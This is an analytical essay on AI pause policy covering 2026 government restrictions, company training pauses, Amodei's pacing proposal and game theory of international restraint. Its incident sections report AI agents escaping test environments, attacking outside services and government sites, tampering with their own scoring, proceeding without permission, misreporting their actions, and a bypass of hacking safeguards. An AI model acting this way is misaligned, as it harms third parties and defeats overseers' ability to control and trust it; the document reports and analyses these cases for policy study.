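Several readers of Grace's post thought "pause now" was too vague to assess. It could mean a ban on training runs above a certain size, one country's moratorium on data centres, or a rule against exceeding today's test scores. The version that politicians passed might exempt intelligence agencies, which would then have the most advanced AI. One reader defended the post as a challenge to anyone who already has a particular pause in mind for later to give a good reason not to start it now.

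Whether an early pause would help a later one depends partly on how the early pause is designed. A limit on large training runs would give inspectors practice at the task they would face in a later pause. A local ban on new data centres would give them very little of that practice, and could still use up voters' patience. One commenter, who worried that a pause when risk is low could backfire, gave about 50-50 odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely.

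### Covid and nuclear power

Grace claimed that doing something once makes it easier to do again. A sceptic responded with the example of Covid, doubting that countries were as ready for a pandemic as they had been in 2020. People agreed beforehand that emergency measures might be necessary, but they agreed less once the measures began, and many now judge them harshly. Opponents have also had years to organise. The sceptic concluded that a first attempt makes a second easier only if people think the first was effective, fair and worthwhile.

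Others replied that lockdowns became unpopular because they disrupted everyone's lives, whereas most people would hardly notice a pause in AI research. They also expected people to react differently to a visibly deadlier disease. One pointed to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed and distributed Covid vaccines in record time, as a model for the next response.

Both sides may be right about Covid, because a country can become better at fighting pandemics while its people become less willing to accept restrictions. Likewise, inspectors could learn a great deal from a first AI pause that also made a second one politically impossible. The risk of a backlash would depend heavily on what stopped. Most users would keep the tools they had if companies trained no new models for six months, but the pause would feel much more like a lockdown if a government switched off tools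 that people relied on for work.

One commenter argued that a regulator whose only incentive is to prevent accidents will never allow a technology to proceed, and cited nuclear power as an example. On this view, an early pause would never end, so there would be no later one. Someone replied that, although governments will not find exactly the right amount of regulation, they have to weigh the danger of too little against the danger of too much. Aviation is a counterexample to the commenter's claim, since its regulators also exist to prevent accidents but routinely approve new aircraft. Still, people who would accept a temporary pause might oppose an early one for fear that it would become permanent.

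### The June 2026 restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A real restriction was in force while people were discussing Grace's post. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against use for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, found what they considered a way round the safeguards. According to Nolan, Amazon's chief executive told the US Treasury Secretary about it on 11 June. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and then imposed export controls. This was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

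The order prohibited any foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government treats giving a foreigner access to such technology as an export, even within the country. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. On 26 June the government allowed some trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls after 18 days, as Channel NewsAsia reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

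Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. A source close to the company told Fortune there was none before that Friday. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, relaying Politico's reporting, says officials spent much of the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. On either account, the government issued a binding order little more than a day after Amazon's warning.

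Some commenters took this as evidence against Grace's claim that braking is slow. One thought a determined government could get about 80 per cent of the way to a proper pause by telling the big American companies to stop, and settle the details later. The same commenter expected a lasting arrangement with China to take longer, but not so long that China would catch up completely.

Others objected that the order had stopped customers from using the models without stopping Anthropic from developing new ones. One called such a pause worse than useless in many ways. Another thought its effect on safety was roughly neutral, because it slightly weakened the incentive to build new models but also greatly reduced outside scrutiny. The ban on foreign employees could also have kept some of Anthropic's safety researchers away from the models.

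The order shows that the US government can act quickly against a single domestic company under existing law. Checking that it worked was easy because anyone could see that the models were offline. To enforce a pause on training, officials would need to know what several companies were running inside their data centres, and they got no practice at that in June.

The episode also offers a little evidence on whether one restriction leads to another. Around the same time, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, giving access only to a small group of vetted partners. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the terms on which the Commerce Department lifted the controls, under which Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious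 activity. The government therefore gained a say in later releases, much as Grace would predict.

But the officials who had learned to restrict a release did not come to support a general slowdown. By October, President Trump was arguing against slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

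The order was also a small test of Bostrom's worry about pointless pauses, because many experts thought it had no good basis. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi quotes Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had read Amazon's findings. She said the researchers had asked Fable to "fix this code" and then used several manual steps to turn its repairs into test scripts. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws.

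Yet the critics did not conclude that the government should lose this power. thezvi wrote that the White House needs to be able to take a model offline for a good reason. Anthropic supported a power to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent process set out in law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but objected to the government choosing the customers. But these critics already accepted some government oversight. An order that seemed pointless could do more damage among people who had opposed regulation from the start.

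### What the public wants

Opinion polls partly support Grace's claim that the public hates AI. In the AP-NORC survey that the Los Angeles Times reported in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast".

People are less hostile to AI when they think about their own lives. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 57 per cent thought AI was bad for society, but only 49 per cent thought it was bad for them personally and 50 per cent thought it was good for them, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A third saw a high risk of human extinction. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow it down, but most also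 thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

An early pause could make a later one harder if China doesn't slow down too. A government could probably win support for a pause that included China, but a pause by the United States alone might lose support as soon as a Chinese company took the lead. People would then have a concrete reason to regret the first pause and oppose a second.

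All these answers are about the pace and effects of AI, not repeated pauses. To learn whether one pause makes people more ready for another, pollsters would have to survey the same people before and after a restriction and compare those who noticed it with those who did not. The autumn polls were taken three or four months after the June restrictions, so they show that the restrictions did not leave most Americans content with the pace of AI, but not whether support for slowing down had risen or fallen since the spring.

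### How much an early pause may cost a later one

Without good evidence on repeated pauses, it helps to know how large the damage to a later pause would have to be before an early one did more harm than good. Suppose a late pause would remove 10 percentage points of catastrophic risk and an early one would remove 1. Let *q* be the chance that the late pause happens if there is no early one, and let *d* be the amount by which an early pause lowers that chance. Waiting removes 10*q* points on average. Pausing early as well removes 1 + 10(*q* − *d*). The early pause is worth making if

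1 + 10(*q* − *d*) > 10*q*

which simplifies to *d* < 0.1. The early pause is therefore worthwhile unless it lowers the chance of the late one by more than 10 percentage points. The table uses a starting chance of 50 per cent.

| Chance of a late pause after an early one | Risk removed by pausing early (points) | Risk removed by waiting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7 | 5 |
| 50% | 6 | 5 |
| 40% | 5 | 5 |
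| 30% | 4 | 5 |

If the late pause would have less than a 10 per cent chance of happening without an early one, the early pause is always better, because it can't lower that chance by more than 10 points. Someone unsure how an early pause would change the chance should use the average change. If an early pause is equally likely to raise or lower the chance by 20 points, the average change is zero and the early pause still removes 1 point of risk. But if it is equally likely to lower the chance by 40 points or raise it by 10, the chance falls by 15 points on average and waiting is better.

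The calculation assumes that the late pause would be equally good with or without an early one. If the early pause used up part of a lead or of the public's patience, the late one might be shorter and remove only 9 points. With a starting chance of 50 per cent, the early pause would then do more harm than good if it lowered the chance of the late one by more than about 5.6 points. If practice made the late pause start sooner and catch more cheating, so that it removed 12 points, that threshold would rise to about 16.7. Fairly small changes in the quality of the late pause therefore change the threshold a lot. The calculation also leaves out the deaths and lost benefits that any delay causes, which would count against an early pause, and any early research that makes the late period safer, which would count in its favour.

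A government can also prepare for a late pause without pausing early. If draft laws and trial inspections raised the chance of a late pause from 50 to 60 per cent, they would lower risk by an extra point on average, as much as the early pause does directly. A government could do both, and the 10-point limit would still determine whether the early pause was worth adding.

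## Pauses by a single developer or country

A developer or country that pauses alone doesn't have to negotiate with its rivals. Carlsmith says such a pause also concentrates power less than a collective one, which someone has to enforce. But the rivals keep working, so the pause gains time only until they catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work in 2026, and those cases give some idea of what a developer can do with a few weeks.

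### How a lead becomes pause time

A developer that uses a six-month lead to pause gains at most six extra months for safety work before its rival reaches the same level. It will probably get less, because it sees only what its rival has released and has to allow for a stronger, unannounced model. It may also want to stay ahead after the pause. If it keeps one month as a margin for error and another as a remaining lead, it can pause for four months.

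When the pause ends, the rival can build the next generation without having done any of the leader's safety work. Unless the leader persuades its rival to use what it learned, or uses its own safer systems to improve everyone's defences, the pause makes only the leader's systems safer. The leader can easily publish a safety method, but the rival may find it expensive to adopt. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new internal monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

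Theft can end the benefit of a pause without warning. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file gets the model without having to train it. If a rival steals the weights two months into a six-month pause, the leader loses the benefit of the other four months. The rival can then use the stolen model to help build a stronger one and overtake the leader while the leader is still paused. Even a 5 per cent chance of theft each month adds up to about a 26 per cent chance over six months.

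Stolen research secrets do slower damage, because a rival that learns how the leader trained its model can skip the failed experiments but still needs the chips, data and staff to repeat the work. Without breaking in, a rival can also use distillation, which means training its own system on the model's answers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants stronger protection against theft and unauthorised distillation, as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

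Racing to gain a lead may also use up more time than the lead provides. Suppose two developers working at a steady pace would both reach a dangerous level of capability in 36 months. One races so that it can pause later, and the other speeds up in response. The first could now reach that level in 24 months and the second in 28. Even if the first pauses for its whole four-month lead, one of them reaches the dangerous level eight months sooner than if neither had raced.

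The race could still be worthwhile if research becomes much more productive near the dangerous level. In this example, the developers lose 12 early months and gain four late ones, so a late month would have to be worth more than three early ones. In the earlier illustration, where people still did 30 per cent of the research, a late month was worth about 2.7 early ones.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits a version of this problem. He wants Anthropic to start a "race to the top", in which its good practices attract staff and customers, and rivals copy those practices. This works best if Anthropic leads, but he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that it could set a good example from second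 place.

### Dropping out of the race

A developer without a lead falls behind if it slows down. Carlsmith calls this dropping out of the race and gives several reasons to do it. The developer may think the risk of continuing is too high, or refuse to be the one that destroys humanity even if somebody else will. It may hope to ease the pressure on other developers. It may also want to act as it hopes everyone in its position would, even if it doesn't expect them to. After dropping out, it could spend more of its resources on safety research.

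A developer that drops out of the race to avoid causing a catastrophe has a moral reason to do so, even if dropping out doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. Whether it also lowers the risk depends on which developers remain. It helps most if the developer was less careful than its competitors, or so close behind them that they were hurrying to stay ahead. If the developer was the most careful, its departure could leave the frontier to less careful ones. Its researchers would also lose access to the most capable models, which they most need to study, unless a competitor gave them access.

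Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once required the company to pause or delay training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety controls, as Firstpost explains in *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The third version, published in February 2026, removed that requirement, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead. It now lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, to reflect the limits of what one developer can do.

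The change is consistent with how a lead limits the value of a pause, since a developer with no lead gains no time before somebody else reaches the same level. But it removes the commitment when the race is closest and developers have the most reason to cut corners. It also leaves Anthropic to judge the size of its own lead. The old promise was never completely firm, because Anthropic could revise it and had warned that it might if competitors did not make similar promises.

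### How large the leads are

Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These are estimates rather than measurements, and as a chief executive he has an interest in how large the gaps appear. A small gap between American developers makes his own company's delays look more generous, and a large American lead over China makes the slowdown he recommends look safer.

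How long a lead lasts also depends on how fast the rival moves after the leader stops. In the table, "a few months" means three months.

| Lead at the normal pace | Rival at half pace | Rival at normal pace | Rival at twice the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (one American company over another) | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 6 months (United States over China, low estimate) | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
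| 12 months (United States over China, high estimate) | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |

A chip shortage could slow the rival down, while AI that helps with research could speed it up. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, as The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If a rival got the same help after the leader stopped, it would catch up in about half the time.

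Release dates are a poor guide to how far one company is ahead of another. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches recounts in *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic could have released the model four months earlier, so the release date understated its lead. Rivals hold models back too, so release dates can also overstate a lead.

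The gap between countries is the difference between their best models. It doesn't measure how many chips each country has, how well its companies guard their secrets, or how quickly it could catch up if its government put its full effort behind AI. The gap can also vary by task. If Chinese models were six months behind at hacking, they could be much closer or much further behind at the research needed to build their successors.

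A third gap is between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. It indicates how soon almost anybody will be able to run a system as capable as today's frontier models and remove its safeguards. A government that pauses cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Test scores may make this gap look smaller than it is, because developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests. If open-weight developers depend on distilling closed models, a pause at the frontier would slow them too.

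### What the companies stopped in 2026

Fortune reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold when it announced these measures on 18 August, but smaller runs and evaluations continued.

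OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and because of early signs that its next model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity. It used the time to cut risky work off from the internet, search its own defences for weaknesses and extend its automatic monitoring. If a monitor now reports a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work onto the new systems first.

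Engineers already knew how to make these repairs, so a few weeks could be enough. According to The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, OpenAI would not tell the Guardian when the slowdown had begun or when it would end, so it is hard to say how long the largest run was delayed.

*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a task and the software in which a model attempts it. The dates suggest that this pause was already under way when Anthropic denied any need to slow down.

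Anthropic paused training because its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It used the time to build a program that detects and blocks attempts to escape from a training environment. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed off until people could review them.

An earlier pause at Anthropic is better evidence of what pausing can achieve. By spring, the company was creating training environments faster than it could check them. In April, it froze all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent, including some where a model could earn a high score without doing the task.

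To see how much such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 faulty environments. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. So the April freeze probably removed a cause of misalignment, although the evidence comes from Anthropic's own simulations.

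The freeze did not remove all of it. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not shown misalignment as severe as the summer's incidents did. A company that relies on such tests to decide when to resume training may resume too early.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. During training, an agent had found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images. Other agents had entered government websites without permission, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

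It is unclear whether this pause has ended. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI writes that it "paused" for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". The past tense suggests that at least some of the paused work has resumed, but the post doesn't confirm this or give a date.

In a separate decision that month, OpenAI also cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it in later versions, so the cancellation kept a faulty product from customers but did not stop development.

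Zvi suggested that Anthropic respond by using its lead to hold back its larger models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up first. Instead, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. By the end of the month it had paused the general release of newer frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse.

Anthropic had also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that no safety incident prompted the delay. The company moved staff to security work, fixed more than 18,000 security issues and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. If its lead was three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of it.

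Part of that time went to protecting the lead itself. As Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month to make its weights harder to steal. The article's author complains that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can check the new one, but accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The company alone decides when the security work is good enough to go ahead with pretraining.

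### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities without halting training. He changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face showed him how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He worries that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

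Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that matter. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He now believes "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment. He proposes three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

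The American lead over China appears too small to provide an extra year or two. If the United States is six to 12 months ahead and China continues at its normal pace, the United States can gain at most six to 12 months, and doing so would use up its lead. Gaining one to two years would also require China to slow to half its normal pace. Limits on chip exports might help slow China, and Amodei supports them, but he gives no estimate of their effect. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, in which case less of the extra time would have to come from China slowing down.

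Amodei's November essay asks Congress to set a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exception for safety work. This slows development by less than the number of days suggests, because researchers can still use the previous model while they wait. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of *w* days costs *w*(1 − 1/*k*) days of progress:

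| Waiting period | New model makes research 1.2 times as fast | New model makes research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.3 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days |

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that only six more generations separate the start of full self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability. On these assumptions, even a 90-day wait would add only 90 to 270 days over those generations. To add a full year, each new model would have to make research more than three times as fast as the last. The wait has the most effect when progress suddenly accelerates, which is the case that worries Amodei most. It also gives people time to examine the new model first.

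Häggström thinks any slowdown of this kind is hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei's offer amounts to slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

The heads of other companies were more welcoming. Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported the proposal. Exame reports in *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) that Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed a "deliberate pace".

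This agreement committed them to very little. Altman said that pacing does not mean stopping, only that progress should be slower than it could be. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk did not back any particular policy. Google, meanwhile, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

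### Why others reject a slowdown

Some critics fear the people who would enforce a slowdown more than they fear AI. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never addresses how to align the officials who would control it. Freedom Bunker reports that he also expects rules written for companies with large legal teams to protect those companies from competition. These are serious objections to a legal speed limit, but they don't apply to a company that delays its own training.

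The investor David Sacks had made a similar argument against requiring approval for new models in August, before Amodei's first essay. He expected that it would create long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same rules. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) answers that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. That is a fair reply about domestic competition, but the city's restaurants don't have unregulated foreign rivals that could overtake them.

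Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". This objection is strongest against a pause longer than the pausing country's lead and much weaker against a six-week delay by a country at least six months ahead, although repeated delays would add up.

Amodei cites the risk from authoritarian states as a reason against a complete pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi asks how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong, and whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant party, since the argument about authoritarian states would then no longer apply.

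Critics in China read the proposal as an attempt to hold their country back. Alberto reports that the Chinese side called it a "Cold War playbook" and the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly. Amodei's support for chip controls makes that accusation easier to believe. The controls may let the United States pause alone for longer, but they also give China a reason to distrust an offer of a joint slowdown.

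## Why rivals find it hard to agree to a global pause

A country that wants to pause frontier training for longer than its lead allows needs its rivals to pause too. The United States and China would both suffer if AI systems took control from humanity, so they have a common interest in preventing it. But each also wants to lead in AI, and neither can be sure what the other would do during a pause. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

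### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often compare AI development to the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve more time than if both had kept quiet. If the AI race works this way, two rival countries would both prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. They would then need something that changes their incentives, such as an enforceable treaty.

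The stag hunt is a more hopeful comparison. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter should go for the stag only if he expects the other to help. Once both are after the stag, neither gains by leaving, so they need confidence in each other more than punishments.

Carlsmith thinks the AI race could be closer to a stag hunt, because a country that races alone may still kill its own people. Which game it is depends on how dangerous each country thinks AI is and how much it would dislike a world run by its rival.

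### A worked example

In Carlsmith's example, a country believes that if it builds superintelligence first, there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction, and if humanity survives, the country will lead the world order that follows. If its rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 per cent, and if humanity survives, the rival will lead. If neither country rushes, the eventual risk is 10 per cent, and the world order that follows will be somewhere between the one it would lead and the one its rival would lead.

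Carlsmith does not put numbers on the outcomes, but doing so shows when one game becomes the other. Suppose the country values its own order at 1, the rival's order at *v* and extinction at 0. Suppose also that it values the shared outcome midway between the two orders, at (1 + *v*)/2.

If the rival holds back, racing is worth 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. Holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2, which is more than 0.5 when *v* is above about 0.11. So a country that thinks life under its rival would be more than about 11 per cent as good as life under its own order should hold back, provided it is sure the rival will too.

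If the rival races, holding back is worth 0.4*v* to the country. Racing gives it a chance to win, and if that chance is one in two, racing is worth 0.25 + 0.2*v*. This is more than 0.4*v* unless the country prefers its rival's order to its own. The table shows the results for two values of *v*.

| What the countries do | Value to the country if *v* = 0.5 | Value to the country if *v* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
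| Both hold back | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| Only this country races | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Only the rival races | 0.2 | 0 |

When *v* is 0.5, the game is a stag hunt, because each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do. When *v* is 0, it is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would still prefer joint restraint to a race, but each gains by racing even if the other holds back. A country would reject joint restraint only if it thought its rival's order would be far worse than extinction (*v* below −0.8).

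A stag hunt doesn't guarantee cooperation. With *v* at 0.5, a country gains 0.175 by holding back if its rival does the same and loses 0.15 if the rival races. It should hold back only if it thinks the rival is at least 46 per cent likely to do so (0.15/0.325). That threshold rises to 84 per cent if *v* is 0.2 and falls to about 23 per cent if *v* is 0.8. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling. A government that announces that its rival will certainly cheat gives the rival a good reason to race.

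Inspections help because they limit the losses from misplaced trust. If the country could discover cheating early enough to recover half of what it would otherwise lose, it would need to be only 30 per cent confident that its rival would comply, instead of 46.

The result also depends on how much safer a joint pause would make AI. If the risk after the pause is *r*, holding back is better than racing alone when *v* is above *r*/(1 − *r*). A pause that lowered the risk only to 40 per cent would require *v* to be above 0.67. Rivals therefore have more reason to agree to a pause when safety research is productive. This favours a late pause if researchers can do more with better AI, but by then the front-runner may be closer to winning and less willing to accept a shared outcome.

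A third possibility is that each country should hold back whatever the other does. Carlsmith points out that a second racing country may add to the danger if its safety methods can fail separately from the first country's. Suppose both build superintelligence, either system could kill everyone, and the two risks are independent. Humanity's chance of survival is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. If the survivors share the world order, joining the race is worth 0.1 × (1 + *v*), which is less than the value of staying out when *v* is above a third. This assumes that the winner does not stop the loser from finishing.

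### When one side doubts the danger

In this example, a government that sees no risk of extinction has no reason to hold back. Racing alone is worth 1 to it, and joint restraint is worth (1 + *v*)/2, which is less unless it values its rival's order as much as its own. It doesn't want a treaty either, because an even race would give it the same expected value as joint restraint, without the delay. Even if the other government fully believes in the danger, it should race too once it expects its rival to race.

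Moderate doubt about the danger has nearly the same effect. Suppose a government thinks each risk is a tenth as large as in the original example, so 5 per cent if it builds first, 6 per cent if its rival does and 1 per cent if both hold back. It should then hold back only if *v* is above 0.92. Evidence that persuades governments of the danger could therefore make a pause more likely than better treaty terms would.

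A sceptical government that is behind in the race may still want a pause. If it has a one in five chance of winning and *v* is 0.5, a race is worth 0.6 to it and a shared outcome 0.75. For one with a four in five chance, the race is worth 0.9. Carlsmith similarly suggests that countries unconvinced about misalignment might join a pause to prevent one country from gaining military supremacy, or to reduce the risks of war and bioterrorism. They would still be tempted to cheat, since they would do better by winning alone than by sharing.

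This analysis treats each country as one player with fixed beliefs. In practice, ministers disagree, elections replace them, and governments sometimes act against their own interests.

### What a global pause could cost

Governments that accept the danger may still think a global pause would do too much harm. Carlsmith worries most about concentration of power. A national regulator can approve new AI systems without building any, as the US aviation regulator does with aircraft. Between countries, no neutral body has that authority, so the power to permit AI development may go to whoever controls the most powerful AI. Rivals might merge their work into a single international project, or one country might become strong enough to impose a pause on the others.

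Racing, too, can concentrate power in whichever company or government wins. A pause would give societies time to put checks on that power. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, making their work transparent and giving their powers an expiry date. That date would limit abuse, but it would also let companies and governments prepare to race again on a known day. Carlsmith leaves open whether restraint would make dangerous concentrations of power more or less likely overall.

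Democracies could also lose ground to authoritarian states if they restricted their own companies and the authoritarian states did not follow. A treaty could have the same effect, because countries that were behind would have time to catch up, and the leading country might have to reveal its methods to foreign inspectors before it could resume development. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump, who puts winning first.

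Carlsmith thinks that people worried about AI safety have often been too reluctant to admit this downside. In the worked example, someone who fears permanent dictatorship would set *v* close to 0 and want to race even if the rival held back. That person may still be taking the risk of extinction into account. But if the risk of building first rose from 50 to more than 55 per cent, even a country with *v* at 0 should hold back when its rival does.

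A treaty could freeze every country at its current level, so that nobody catches up. But a freeze that protects the American lead is less attractive to China. Suppose the terms give the leading country 70 per cent of the influence over the shared outcome and the other country 30. The other country should then hold back only if *v* is above 0.37, rather than 0.11. Each side can make the deal safer for itself by asking for more influence, but that makes the other side more likely to refuse.

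Armed forces may demand an exemption from a pause. Military and commercial AI already overlap in the United States, where the government has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million (Patell and Guest, 2026, *Demonstrating Restraint*). An exempt project could keep training stronger models with less outside scrutiny, and a misaligned military system would be no safer than a misaligned commercial one. Rivals would also suspect that civilian work had moved into military projects. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman system for playing the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. A narrower exemption could let armed forces use existing models but not train more capable ones.

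Finally, enforcing a pause could lead to conflict. If a country expelled the inspectors and resumed training, others might attack its data centres with cyberattacks or air strikes. Carlsmith notes that a treaty could prepare for this by having countries build approved data centres where other members could attack them. The threat might deter cheating, but carrying it out could start a war between great powers that itself endangered humanity's future. Racing could also lead to war, since a country that fears its rival's superintelligence may attack before it is finished.

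### Agreement, pressure or sabotage

The United States and China would join a fully voluntary agreement only if each expected to be better off. Carlsmith cites a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues for the two countries to cooperate in promoting a treaty that would halt further AI progress. Neither country would have command over the other, but each would need some assurance that the other was not secretly continuing.

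A coalition could instead pressure countries that refused. In 2024 Amodei proposed that democracies secure the chip supply, limit their adversaries' access and use AI to gain military superiority. They would then offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported them. His June 2026 essay again presents cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Carlsmith observes that such a coalition could also enforce a pause, although the 2024 plan was not specifically about safety.

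Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested a similar plan, in which the United States offers China a deal once it is clear that America will win the race. China would accept AI limits and safety rules in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference. Such pressure can work on a government that doesn't believe in misalignment. However, the coalition first has to race to build its lead, which may use up the time it wants to save for safety. The losing country might also attack before it receives the offer, or reject it because it doesn't trust the promise.

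Countries might also restrain one another by threatening sabotage. In Carlsmith's summary, Hendrycks and colleagues hope that governments will hold back from dangerous AI projects because rivals could damage those projects. This requires no treaty, and a sceptical government has a reason to comply if it expects to lose its project otherwise. Carlsmith sees this as an advantage but thinks such an arrangement looks dangerously unstable, because it depends on neither side finding a good defence. Better security at AI companies could weaken it, since measures that stop a rival from stealing a model may also stop sabotage. Saboteurs might also damage safety research, mistaking it for an attempt to build stronger AI.

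These methods can overlap. China might sign a treaty voluntarily, but partly because chip controls had made racing harder. Carlsmith therefore thinks a purely voluntary deal is less likely than some form of international restraint.

### How a state can make its promises believable

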